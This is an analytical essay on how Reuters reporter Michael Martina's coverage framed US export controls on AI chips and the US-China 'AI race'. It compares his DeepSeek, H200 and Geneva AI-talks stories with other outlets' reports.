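# How Michael Martina's Reuters coverage framed the US-China AI race

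## Martina's reporting and the export-control dispute

Michael Martina covers US-China relations for the news agency Reuters. Most of his stories concern diplomacy, security and trade. A few concern who may buy artificial intelligence (AI) chips and whether Washington and Beijing can talk about AI's dangers. Newspapers and websites from Japan to South Africa reprint his work.

Martina's articles on chips cover a dispute over US export controls that has run since 2022. Export controls are rules that require a licence for selling certain goods abroad or forbid the sale outright, and the US government uses them to restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Supporters regard these chips as a chokepoint, a supply that one side controls and its rival needs, because without them Chinese companies have less compute, the processing power for training and running AI models. Opponents answer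 that the controls reduce American firms' sales and drive Chinese buyers to Chinese suppliers. Journalists and politicians often describe the dispute as an "AI race", a contest that one country will win. There appears to be no published study of Martina's coverage, so judging how far he adopts that description, and what he leaves out by doing so, requires reading the articles themselves.

### A wide beat with little about chips

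Martina's bylines on China go back at least to 2012. South Africa's Mail & Guardian credits him on reports about the escape of the Chinese activist Chen Guangcheng (April 2012), Dennis Rodman's return from North Korea (September 2013) and a subdued Lunar New Year (January 2014). He shared the last byline with John Ruwitch and Ben Blanchard. By May 2024 his byline was appearing on stories with a Washington dateline.

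The Japan Times, which reprints Reuters stories, lists 20 by Martina from September 2024 to June 2025. Only one is mainly about AI chips, a report of 24 June 2025 that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek was helping China's military and had evaded export controls. Three concern Taiwan and two concern Israel's strikes on Iran. Others cover the American officials who shared Yemen war plans in a chat group, BlackRock's purchase of ports along the Panama Canal, and visa sanctions on Thai officials. Several cover matters related to the chip dispute, such as Georgia Tech ending its Chinese partnerships over military ties and the Pentagon adding Tencent and the battery maker CATL to its list of firms that it believes work with China's military. Another covers China's own curbs on rare earths, which carmakers warned in May 2025 could halt their production.

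An earlier version of the same Japan Times author page goes back to April 2024 and adds six stories, including one about semiconductors passing illegally through China to Russia. Together, the two versions list 26 stories over 14 months, one of which is about AI chips.

One in 26 is not a reliable measure of how much of Martina's work concerns AI, because editors in Tokyo chose these stories for their own readers. They left out at least one relevant story from the period the earlier list covers. Martina co-wrote that report, on US-China talks about AI risk in Geneva, in May 2024. Still, the general picture probably holds. He looks like a foreign-policy reporter whose beat sometimes includes AI, and such a reporter would probably approach chips through the State Department and Congress more often than through engineers or AI researchers.

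### Who writes a Reuters story

Reuters sells its reports to other publishers, and several people handle a story before a reader sees it. The Geneva report shows most of the steps. The wire copy, *UPDATE 1-US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, has a joint byline for Martina and Hunnicutt. According to a line above their names, this version adds a White House statement in paragraph 7, so Reuters had already sent out at least one version without it. A credit at the foot lists both reporters and the editor, David Gregorio. The website version, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* (Martina and Hunnicutt, 2024), has the same words and credits, but someone split an early paragraph in two, which moved the White House statement to paragraph 8. Neither copy shows which reporter obtained which quotation or wrote which sentence.

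The credits on other stories show a further division of labour. Potkin and Mo reported *Nvidia kept some China customers in the dark* from Singapore and Beijing, and a third journalist, Che Pan, received a credit for "additional reporting", the agency's term for a contribution too small for the byline. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis, Freifeld and Shetti, 2025) involved three reporters, in San Francisco, New York and Bengaluru, and two editors. Sometimes the reporters do not write the text. Douglas Busvine wrote a story about the Chinese chipmaker SMIC from reporting by Horwitz, Freifeld and colleagues (2020).

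Some republished versions of the DeepSeek story omit Martina's name. The Japan Times lists the story under his name, but Air Freight News' *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says* credits the same report only to "Reuters". NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* names no reporter, and a note at the end says NDTV's staff edited nothing "except for the headline", so the headline may be theirs. None of the three names a co-author, though there may have been one.

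The DeepSeek story also circulated in two wordings. In Profit's *DeepSeek aids China’s military and evaded export controls, US official says*, the second paragraph describes "a growing conviction in Washington" that people had exaggerated DeepSeek's capabilities and that the company relied heavily on US technology. NDTV's copy has the same sentence in the twelfth paragraph, with "skepticism" in place of "conviction". The different word hardly affects the meaning, but the sentence is much less prominent in NDTV's copy because many readers never reach the twelfth paragraph. The Japan Times' summary also has "conviction", so the change probably happened at Reuters and not at one of its customers. It is unclear whether Martina or an editor made it.

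For these reasons, an article counts as Martina's here only if a byline, credit line or author page names him. This rule excludes some relevant articles. Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025), an important report on the loosening of the controls, credits only the agency in the copy that Profit published, so it can be used as evidence about Reuters but not about Martina. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) covers a subject very close to that of Martina's DeepSeek story, but it credits only Stephen Nellis.

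The articles below pass the test and touch on AI or on chips.

| Date | Article | Martina's credit | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks | Joint byline with Trevor Hunnicutt | AI diplomacy |
| 22 July 2024 | Illicit chip flows to Russia seen slowing in China | Author page; no co-author shown | Semiconductors for Russia's military |
| 8 September 2024 | Georgia Tech to end China partnerships following concerns over military ties | Author page; no co-author shown | University research, including semiconductors |
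| 7 January 2025 | U.S. adds Tencent and CATL to list of firms ... | Author page; no co-author shown | Pentagon list of companies |
| 24 June 2025 | DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, U.S. official says | Author page; no co-author shown | AI chips and military use |

Other credited articles may well exist, since no newspaper reprints everything the agency sends out. Only the first and last of these five are about AI. Those two can be read closely, but they are weak evidence for any claim about a reporter's habits.

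### The chips and the rules

Readers of those texts need some knowledge of a policy that has changed direction several times. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* traces the tightening of semiconductor controls to 2018. The U.S. government's stated aims were to restrict China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them, to curtail the computing and AI applications that depend on them, and to keep the United States in the lead.

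The US restricted exports of the best AI chips to China in August 2022. *Walling Off China* (The Wire China, 2025) recounts that Biden administration officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could acquire Nvidia's H100, and while China's own chipmaking was still weak. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi then visited Taiwan, and China responded with warships, aircraft and missiles. A former official recalled that this created an "enabling environment" for the controls, but denied that they were a direct response. Later that month, the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China. Nvidia made the requirement public on 31 August, and *Nvidia says U.S. has imposed new license requirement for future exports* (Mathews, 2022) reported it in one sentence.

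Nvidia responded by building slower chips for the Chinese market. It announced the H800 in March 2023. Industry experts cited by the Taipei Times (2023) expected it to take 10 to 30 percent longer than Nvidia's fastest US chips on some AI tasks and to double some costs, which would hinder Chinese companies without cutting them off. After Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, Nvidia followed with a weaker chip, the H20.

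In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well. The Commerce Department extended the requirement to AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips, according to its statement in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. According to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, the administration reversed itself in July and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. Martina's DeepSeek story appeared between those two decisions, when official policy was unusually restrictive.

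President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, and that the US government would take 25% of the sales. American firms had only recently moved on from the H200. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Reuters cited, estimated that it was almost six times as powerful as the H20, the deliberately weakened Nvidia chip it would replace for Chinese buyers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. The institute estimated that they were about 1.5 times as fast as the H200 for training AI models and five times as fast for running them.

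The formal rule followed in January 2026, with conditions. A third-party laboratory must test the chips before they leave for China, as The Standard's *US gives green light to Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* reported, and Nvidia must certify that enough H200s remain available in the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the quantity the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must also ensure that no chip goes to military, intelligence or weapons uses. Companies that rent out computing power face further conditions, according to the law firm Fenwick, including physical security at the site and checks that customers do not pass on a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model)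 to undisclosed users.

At the time of the DeepSeek story, the export controls still had a large gap: a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could in most cases lawfully use one over the internet, for example in a Malaysian data centre. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department moved against this practice and chip smuggling on 16 November 2026, as Trump was travelling to China to meet President Xi Jinping. The controls now cover the use of advanced chips as well as their sale. According to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026), a data centre in any country needs a licence from Washington before it can supply firms based in China, or in several other countries, with large amounts of computing power from these chips.

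Sales had meanwhile grown. Days later, a House committee announced that the government had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that some of the approvals went to companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms, a list Martina had written about in January 2025. The approved chips were not necessarily delivered, and Beijing has at times told Chinese companies to avoid American chips.

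These reversals reflect a disagreement about the effects of export controls. Supporters of tight controls expect advanced chips to strengthen China's military, while supporters of some sales expect a ban to strengthen Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, by handing it Nvidia's customers. The investment director Nori Chiou made the argument about Huawei to Potkin and Mo when the H20 restriction came in, and by December 2025 Trump administration officials were using it to defend the H200 decision. Both sides appeal to American advantage over China, so an article can quote both fairly and still present the issue as a race.

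### Reading for the frame

Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, gave the usual definition of a frame in *Framing* (1993). To frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient in a text, in a way that promotes a particular definition of a problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. Salient information is noticeable and memorable, and a writer can make information more salient through placement or repetition. Entman's example was American news about foreign civil wars during the Cold War, in which reporters presented the wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral fault and US support for the other side as the remedy. He insisted that omissions matter as much as inclusions, because readers seldom consider a possibility that nobody has shown them.

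News stories can frame the same event differently without any of them being false. One story about the H20 restriction of April 2025 focused on a $5.5 billion loss for Nvidia, another on Chinese customers whom Nvidia had not warned, and a third, in a trade publication, on a new licensing requirement. A reader of the first is likely to think about the policy's cost to an American company, while a reader of the third may wonder how to comply.

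Four questions turn Entman's definition into a method for reading Martina's articles:

- What problem does the article put first, and whom does it hold responsible?
- Whom does it quote, and in what order?
- What remedy follows if the reader accepts that account of the problem?
- Does AI appear anywhere as a danger to everyone, through accident, misuse or loss of control, or does agreement between the two countries appear as a serious option?

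The second question needs some care because paragraphs move between versions of a Reuters story. A source's position is weak evidence of anyone's priorities, since the same source may open one copy and close another. It is somewhat better evidence if a kind of source is missing from every copy. The fourth question comes from Entman's point about omission and is the easiest to apply unfairly. A 700-word report on smuggled chips need not discuss the loss of control over AI, and the omission means little until it is compared with what other journalists included when covering the same event.

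## What the chip articles emphasise

Martina wrote the June 2025 DeepSeek story with Stephen Nellis. The Bangkok Post names both reporters on its copy, *DeepSeek aids China's military, evades export ban* (Martina and Nellis, 2025), while the Japan Times lists only Martina. Nellis often covers Nvidia, so some of the material about the company may be his. Freifeld and Alper wrote the 9 December 2025 report on President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales, and a credit at the end lists Martina for additional reporting. Neither article shows what Martina would have emphasised on his own.

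### What the official alleged about DeepSeek

The DeepSeek story rests mainly on an interview with one senior State Department official, who spoke on condition of anonymity. The official said that the company had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, soldiers included, but the official said that this support went "above and beyond open-source access". There were also more specific allegations:

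- Procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and of organisations tied to its defence industry mention DeepSeek more than 150 times. The company has also provided technology services to PLA research institutions.
- DeepSeek passes user information and statistics to Beijing's surveillance apparatus.
- It tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get round US export controls, and it was seeking remote access to US chips in data centres there.
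- It has access to "large volumes" of Nvidia's restricted H100 chips.

The article qualifies most of these. Reuters could not verify the procurement data, and the number would prove little by itself, since a tender for software that runs on DeepSeek's free models would mention the company even if it had no part in the work. Technology services would be better evidence of willing help, but the article names no institution and gives no example. Other Reuters reporters later saw a dozen PLA tenders that indicated use of DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs* (2025). Those tenders are evidence that the army wants the models, but they don't establish what role the company played.

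Martina and Nellis add that Chinese law requires companies to hand over data on request. They also mention US lawmakers' earlier claim that DeepSeek sends American users' data to China through infrastructure connected to a state-owned telecoms company. Neither point confirms that DeepSeek was already sharing data with the surveillance authorities.

The H100 allegation has more support. Three sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the US ban. They put the number far below 50,000, the figure the head of another AI start-up gave in a television interview in January. Reuters could not verify the number either. The official and the three sources may both be right, because "large volumes" could mean a few thousand chips. Nvidia disagreed with all of them, saying its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100".

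Most remote access was legal. The article gives two exceptions, which apply when the Chinese company is on a US trade blacklist or when the exporter knows that its chips are helping the company to develop weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek was not on a blacklist. The official mentioned shell companies and remote data centres in the same sentence, so a reader could easily take both for violations.

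These qualifications come late in the article. In NDTV's 31-paragraph version, ten of the first 17 paragraphs report what the official said or declined to say, and none of the later ones do. The three sources appear in the 23rd paragraph, Nvidia's denial in the 25th and the legality of remote access in the 28th. The Taipei Times ended its version after the 19th paragraph, so its readers got the official's allegations without any of these qualifications.

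The article does not name anyone it quotes, including the Nvidia spokesman. DeepSeek and two Chinese ministries did not answer Reuters' questions. Officials often speak anonymously when they discuss government information, but here anonymity keeps readers from judging how much the main source knew or why they gave the interview.

### Whether DeepSeek "evaded" the controls

The usual headline, probably written by an editor, was "DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says". It presents an attempt to evade the controls as a success and attributes that claim to the official. According to the article, DeepSeek "sought to use" shell companies and was "employing workarounds", but the official declined to say whether it had successfully evaded the controls. The opening paragraph also uses "sought". The Bangkok Post's "evades export ban" has the same fault as the usual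 headline.

DeepSeek may well still have evaded the controls. The best evidence in the article comes from the three sources, who said the company had acquired H100s after the ban. The article also notes that Singapore had charged three men with fraud in a case that local media linked to the movement of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek.

Nvidia's denial is only weak evidence against this, because the company had a commercial interest in the answer and a spokesman told Reuters in October 2025 that it cannot track individual resales of its products. Some of its records do fit its account. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) describes a letter in which John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, cited Nvidia records about tuning DeepSeek's R1 model for H800 processors. That would explain how DeepSeek built R1, but DeepSeek could also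 have owned H100s.

Later reports concern a newer chip, the Blackwell. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the technology news site The Information reported that smugglers had installed Blackwells in data centres abroad, waited for them to pass inspection, then dismantled them and shipped them to China for DeepSeek's use. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), an anonymous US official also said that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwells. Neither report proves anything about H100s in June 2025, but together they make evasion more likely. The word "evaded" was therefore probably accurate, though the attribution "US official says" was not.

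Profit's copy is probably later than NDTV's, because it seems to correct a sentence about DeepSeek's abilities. NDTV's copy reports "skepticism" that they "may have been exaggerated", which literally means doubt that they were exaggerated, the opposite of the intended meaning. Profit's copy has "conviction" instead. It also includes a line, missing from NDTV's, saying that Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer DeepSeek to their cloud customers.

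If Profit's copy is the later one, someone at Reuters chose to put the sentence about exaggeration in the second paragraph. That sentence fits awkwardly with the warning about China's military, since an overrated company that relies on American technology is less frightening than a brilliant one. But both points favour tighter controls. If DeepSeek needed American chips, its success is a reason to guard them better and no longer shows that China can do without them.

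### Who speaks about the H200

The December story opens with "China hardliners in Washington", who "slammed" the decision because China could use the chips to "supercharge its military". A longer Reuters version dated the same day adds Democratic lawmakers to the opening sentence. The table lists everyone quoted in either version. It leaves out Trump because both versions only summarise his social media post.

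| Speaker | Role | Position on the sales | First version | Longer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Carson | Former Under Secretary of the Army | Against | Yes | Yes |
| David Sacks | White House AI czar | For | Yes | Yes |
| Stewart Baker | Former Homeland Security and National Security Agency official | Against | Yes | Yes |
| Saif Khan | Former National Security Council director under Biden | Against | Yes | No |
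| James Mulvenon | Expert on China's military | Expects a limited effect | Yes | Yes |
| Kush Desai | White House spokesman | For | No | Yes |
| Liu Pengyu | Chinese embassy spokesman | None stated | No | Yes |
| Ron Wyden | Democratic senator | Against | No | Yes |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi | Democratic representative | Against | No | Yes |

Critics outnumber defenders three to one in the first version and four to two in the longer one. The defence in the first version is even weaker than that count suggests, because Sacks's quote comes from a January event, eleven months before the decision. The longer version adds a current White House response in the fifth paragraph, ahead of Sacks. It also includes a Chinese comment, in which Liu asked the US for "concrete actions" to keep global supply chains stable and did not mention the H200.

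The added Democrats changed the story more than the numbers did. In the first version, most of the critics are former security officials, whereas Wyden and Krishnamoorthi belong to the opposition party. Wyden's remark that Trump had been "taken to the cleaners by China yet again" is as much about Trump as about chips. The longer version also drops Khan, who had warned that the sales could "supercharge China's military modernization". Its first sentence still uses "supercharge", although nobody quoted below it uses the word.

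The Australian agency AAP edited the story further, publishing the longer version as *Nvidia chip sales to China sparks US security concerns* (Freifeld and Alper). Its copy lacks the sentence "But many in Washington disagree", the reporters' own description of opinion in the capital. It also lacks "which Beijing denies" after the claims that China steals American intellectual property and turns commercial technology to military use, leaving those claims unanswered.

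### Chokepoint, revenue and business

Before reading these articles, one could reasonably expect them to treat compute as a chokepoint, to set national security against industry revenue, or to set hawks against business.

The idea of a chokepoint fits both articles, though the word appears in neither. Martina and Nellis write that DeepSeek's rise "relied heavily on U.S. technology". In the December story, Carson warns of a Chinese military with "AI built on U.S. chips", and Khan says that the sales could "erode America's advantages". Like these critics, Sacks treats China's demand for American chips as an asset. He wants to preserve that demand by selling, so that Chinese companies have less reason to catch up, while the critics want to use it by refusing to sell.

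Some passages fit less well. Nvidia told Martina and Nellis that it was "effectively out of the China data center market" and that only competitors such as Huawei now served that market. If so, the US no longer controlled the whole supply. Baker calls it "a delusion" to think that H200 sales could keep China dependent, because he expects Beijing to build its own industry whatever Washington does. If he is right, a ban would not prevent this either, although it might still slow China down for some years.

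A contrast between security and revenue fits the articles less well. Carson comes closest to it when he says the decision "puts our competitive edge up for sale" for "a 25% cut of chip exports", but that cut goes to the US government, not to Nvidia. The reporters do say Trump was seeking overseas markets for American companies, and in the same sentence they mention China's curbs on rare earths, which suggests a trade bargain as a further motive. Desai denied any trade-off, describing the policy as one of AI dominance "without compromising on national security". In the DeepSeek story, revenue comes up only in Nvidia's remark about its lost market.

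By comparison, Reuters' *Taking 15% Cut of Nvidia's China Sales Creates New Risks* (2025) sets security against revenue. It covers an earlier deal on the weaker H20 chip and starts from the principle that companies could not buy their way around export controls. Krishnamoorthi says the deal makes security principles look "negotiable for the right fee", and analysts estimate the cost to Nvidia's profit margins. Nellis wrote the story from colleagues' reporting, and Martina is not credited.

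In the December story, the hawks' opponent is the Trump administration. Neither version quotes anyone from a company, so it is inaccurate to describe the dispute as hawks against business. Sacks defends the sales in terms of national rivalry, saying that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost". A reader could call him a hawk who prefers a different way to compete with China.

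The reporters introduce Mulvenon as one of "some China hawks" who "see the impact as more limited". The hawk label fits his record, since one of his reports helped persuade the first Trump administration to sanction the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Yet his quoted words are close to Baker's. He says that Beijing does not intend to depend on Nvidia or other Western technology in the long run, "so these gains will likely be transitory". "These gains" probably means what the US would get from the sales. If so, he is doubting Sacks's case and not addressing whether the chips would help China's military. The contrast with the other hawks comes mostly from the reporters' introduction, though he may have told them more than they quoted.

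The December story quotes no one from business, though business has a part in the dispute. When the formal rule came out, Reuters' *US approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China with some conditions* (2026) quoted Nvidia making the same argument as Sacks, that the administration's critics were "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors". In November 2026, Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that Nvidia and Jensen Huang, who had resigned as its chief executive days earlier, had been "key drivers of the argument for selling chips to China as a strategy", according to the copy published by AsiaOne. The December story does not mention that Nvidia had helped to promote the strategic case for the sale.

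Martina has no credit on the January story either. Of his other credited work, the Georgia Tech story of September 2024 is the closest to chips. In The Japan Times' summary, US lawmakers ask the university about its research with China's Tianjin University on advanced semiconductors. Security is again the main concern, and companies and their revenue do not come up. In that case Washington wants to withhold knowledge, which is much harder to control than a supply of chips.

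### Where the race appears

The phrase "AI race" occurs once in the DeepSeek article. Martina and Nellis explain that the US restricted the H100 because of "Washington's concerns" that China could use it to strengthen its military or "jump ahead in the AI race". They attribute the worry to Washington but use the phrase as their own, without quotation marks, and "the" presents the race as a fact that readers already know about. Still, this is half a sentence in a long article mostly about military ties and smuggled chips.

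The December story does not use the word "race" in any of the three copies. Its language of contest comes mainly from the people it quotes, such as Carson on the "competitive edge", Sacks on having "lost" and Krishnamoorthi on "our top strategic competitor". When the reporters write that Chinese firms might try to "catch up" with Nvidia, they are summarising the administration's argument. This careful attribution keeps the reporters from endorsing the contest, but the story gives readers no other way to see the matter. The American speakers argue about how to stay ahead of China, and none of them asks whether that is the right aim.

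Both articles lead with the danger that China's military will benefit from American technology. The DeepSeek story holds a Chinese company responsible. The reporters themselves asked whether the US would respond with further controls or sanctions, and the official had "nothing to announce at this time". Critics in the December story blame the Trump administration, and the obvious remedy is to stop the sales. Neither article presents AI as a danger to both countries through accident or loss of control, and no one in either article proposes an agreement about it. Liu's appeal concerns supply chains.

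## The same events in other reports

The DeepSeek and H200 stories are both about chips, and a story about chips may stress rivalry simply because of its subject. Comparing reports of the same event mostly removes that explanation, because if several journalists had the same information, the journalist or an editor chose what to put first in each report. A few such comparisons can show that another emphasis was possible, but not how often Martina made a given choice or why.

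### The Geneva talks of May 2024

The article Martina wrote with Trevor Hunnicutt about the Geneva talks on reducing AI risks is the main evidence against any claim that he leaves out safety and cooperation. By the third paragraph of the wire copy, they report that the State Department had pressed China and Russia to match US declarations that only humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Later, a US official says that the US and China are competing to shape the rules on AI but hope to explore whether some could be "embraced by all countries", and that "communication on critical AI risks can make the world safer".

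The article also reports firm limits on this cooperation. In its opening sentence, the officials insist that Washington's policies were not up for negotiation. Another official rules out technical collaboration and joint research on frontier AI, and complains that China's use of AI has often undermined the security of the US and its allies. Even the word "guardrails", which usually refers to safety rules, here means a plan to keep American AI models away from China and Russia.

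Nobody in the article explains what the "critical AI risks" are. The only specific dangers it mentions are a machine making a nuclear decision and China's uses of AI. Accidents and loss of control don't come up. The article treats agreement as a serious option, but it gives readers little idea of why AI might be dangerous to everyone.

Other reporters heard the same briefing. Han's *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, in the South China Morning Post, quotes the official's words about technical collaboration exactly as Reuters did. Keaten's (2024) *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence*, for the Associated Press (AP), describes a phone call with anonymous officials who made the same complaint about China, so it was probably the same briefing.

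Keaten's preview is the closest match to the Reuters article, since it appeared on the same day and also quotes no outside experts. It opens with the risks of AI and "ways to set shared standards to manage it", and it leaves out the refusal to negotiate. The only race it mentions is one among governments "to figure out how to rein in artificial intelligence". Keaten did add that Washington had been vying to stay ahead of Beijing on AI in weapons systems, so the account is not purely cooperative. The preview does not mention nuclear weapons.

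Han began with the risks of AI and how the two countries define "risk" and "safety". Han reported the refusal to negotiate much later, along with the official's statement that Washington was open to starting a channel to discuss its technology policies. The Reuters article does not include that statement. Han also said that those policies included the chip controls of October 2022. Martina and Hunnicutt never mention chips, so a reader new to the subject would not know what Washington was refusing to negotiate.

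The Reuters article is more hopeful than Han's in one respect. Han quoted the second official giving a self-interested reason for the talks, that American credibility with other countries "will be enhanced if we're seen as engaging seriously" with China. Martina and Hunnicutt instead used the remarks about shared rules and a safer world.

Han also cited an outside expert, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who said that China wanted insight, influence and the image of a responsible power. He thought that Chinese policy experts supported keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, but that the subject was "politically unappealing" to the leadership. Han also listed signs of cooperation, such as China's co-sponsorship of a US-led United Nations resolution on AI two months earlier. The Reuters article has no outside expert or comparable list, and its only indication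 of Beijing's position is a sentence about "controllable" Chinese AI.

The Associated Press report *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, published on the day of the talks, went furthest toward a safety frame. It opens by saying that the envoys were discussing how to keep AI technologies from becoming "existential risks", a phrase that no one quoted in the story uses. Jason Glassberg, a security consultant, worries most about deepfakes, while Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security warns of severe accidents and calls human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear". Another copy of the AP story, with the same headline, has "the promise and perils of artificial intelligence" instead of existential risks. One phrase in an agency's opening sentence is therefore poor evidence of how the agency saw the event.

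| Account | Opening emphasis | Nuclear weapons | US technology controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martina and Hunnicutt | Reducing risk, with US policies not negotiable | Near the top | In the first sentence, but not explained |
| Keaten | Risks and shared standards | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Han | Risks and how each side defines them | Near the end | In the second half, with chips named |
| Associated Press, day of the talks | "Existential risks" | Discussed by Scharre | Not mentioned |

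The White House statement before the talks mentions only risk and safety. The refusal to negotiate came from the official at the briefing, who introduced the subject with "To be very clear". Unlike AP's reporter, Martina and Hunnicutt followed their sources' emphasis by putting the refusal in their first sentence.

Later events make their choice look reasonable. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that after the meeting the US said it had raised China's "misuse of AI", while Beijing objected to American "restrictions and pressure". *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, adds that the two sides also discussed how to promote AI's development. The early attention to nuclear weapons was also justified, because President Biden and President Xi agreed later in 2024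 that humans should control decisions on using them, according to *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (Chen, 2026).

### Three other ways into the H200 story

The Reuters story on the H200 decision, to which Martina contributed reporting, began with the anger of China hardliners, while Semafor, the news site that first reported the decision, began with the deal. Albergotti (2025), in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, wrote that the deal would give Nvidia access to a huge market "while ensuring US technology remains the standard worldwide". The quoted words present the administration's hope as a certain result. The Semafor story does not mention China's military, the main concern in the Reuters story.

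Albergotti put the case for export controls at the end, under the label "Room for Disagreement", but the case is substantial. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) argues that without the controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips might have been built in China. He cites DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang's admission is better evidence of the controls' effect than a prediction from a former official in Washington, because his company is subject to them.

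Semafor's story is also more openly about a race than Reuters's. In an opinion section, Albergotti calls for more research funding and doubts that the US is doing everything it can "to win the race with China". So race language doesn't depend on hostility to chip sales.

Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) led with Huawei, reporting that Trump judged the security risk to be lower because the company already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from a complete ban to exporting everything in order to overwhelm Huawei. This account gives a reason for the decision other than revenue and makes the critics' fears look less pressing. But it comes from one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations. It also leaves open how many such systems Huawei could make, which matters because a few fast systems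 would not replace a large supply of chips.

Some of these differences come from the journalists' tasks. Semafor had a scoop, Bloomberg was explaining the decision, and Freifeld and Alper were collecting reactions to it. Reuters had also published a separate report on the announcement. The hardliners' place at the top of the reaction story is therefore weak evidence that Reuters, let alone Martina, thought their objections were the most important part of the news.

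The New York Times raised AI safety in its coverage of the chip dispute, but in a story about a proposal in Congress rather than the H200 decision. The proposal would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American companies before selling them to Chinese ones. The story focused on lobbying by Nvidia, which dismissed the Republican plan as the work of AI "doomers", people who worry that the technology could destroy humanity. Readers learned that such people exist and that Nvidia found it useful to associate its opponents with them, but the story did not examine the danger itself. The plan's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, defended it on grounds unrelated to that danger, as an "America First" measure to keep chips from enemies.

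Still, the Times story adds context by giving Nvidia a central role. The company had as much as $50 billion a year in Chinese sales at stake and was trying to shape how politicians understood the dispute.

### How the DeepSeek allegation travelled

Other Reuters reporters wrote about the same Chinese company, and their stories suggest that the emphasis on security was not unique to Martina.

Within days of the DeepSeek article, its co-author Nellis reported on the No Adversarial AI Act, a bill to bar US executive agencies from using AI models from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A federal council would list the banned models, and agencies could get exemptions for purposes such as research. Nellis quotes only John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, who says that "hostile AI systems have no business operating inside our government". He includes no response from DeepSeek or from critics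 of the bill. On this evidence, Martina's work relies no more heavily on Washington's China critics than his colleague's does.

The second paragraph repeats the allegation that DeepSeek is aiding China's military. In the original, a senior official alleged this in an anonymous interview. Here, the official "has concluded" it. That wording may be fair if the official was passing on a government assessment, but it suggests a finding where the original gave readers only a statement. The "large volumes" of restricted H100s have become large volumes of "Nvidia's chips". This leaves out that the chips were restricted, which matters because DeepSeek could lawfully own some Nvidia chips. Nvidia's denial is also missing.

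The paragraph says the bill "comes after" the Reuters report. This suggests the two are connected, although the lawmakers had presumably drafted the bill before the report came out.

By January 2026, the allegation had changed again. In a story about Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek, Nellis wrote that Reuters had reported the previous year that "U.S. officials believe DeepSeek is aiding China's military". The June 2025 article this refers to relied on a single official for the claim, though others may well have shared the view by January. A claim can grow stronger in this way without anyone inventing anything, because background sentences have to be short and qualifications are the easiest part to cut.

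In the letter covered by the January story, Moolenaar accused Nvidia of helping DeepSeek train its models efficiently, but he acknowledged that there was no public sign of military use at the time and that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as "a legitimate commercial partner". Nvidia replied that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military, "with millions to spare". If that is right, American chips matter much less to the Chinese military than critics suppose, though Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so.

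The same story reuses language from the H200 dispute. Nellis writes that China hawks feared the chips would "supercharge Beijing's military and erode the U.S. advantage in AI". The former official Saif Khan had used the verbs "supercharge" and "erode" in the first version of the December story. A month later, Reuters was presenting his warning as the view of hawks in general. Martina has no credit on the January story, so this phrasing is at least as much the agency's habit as his.

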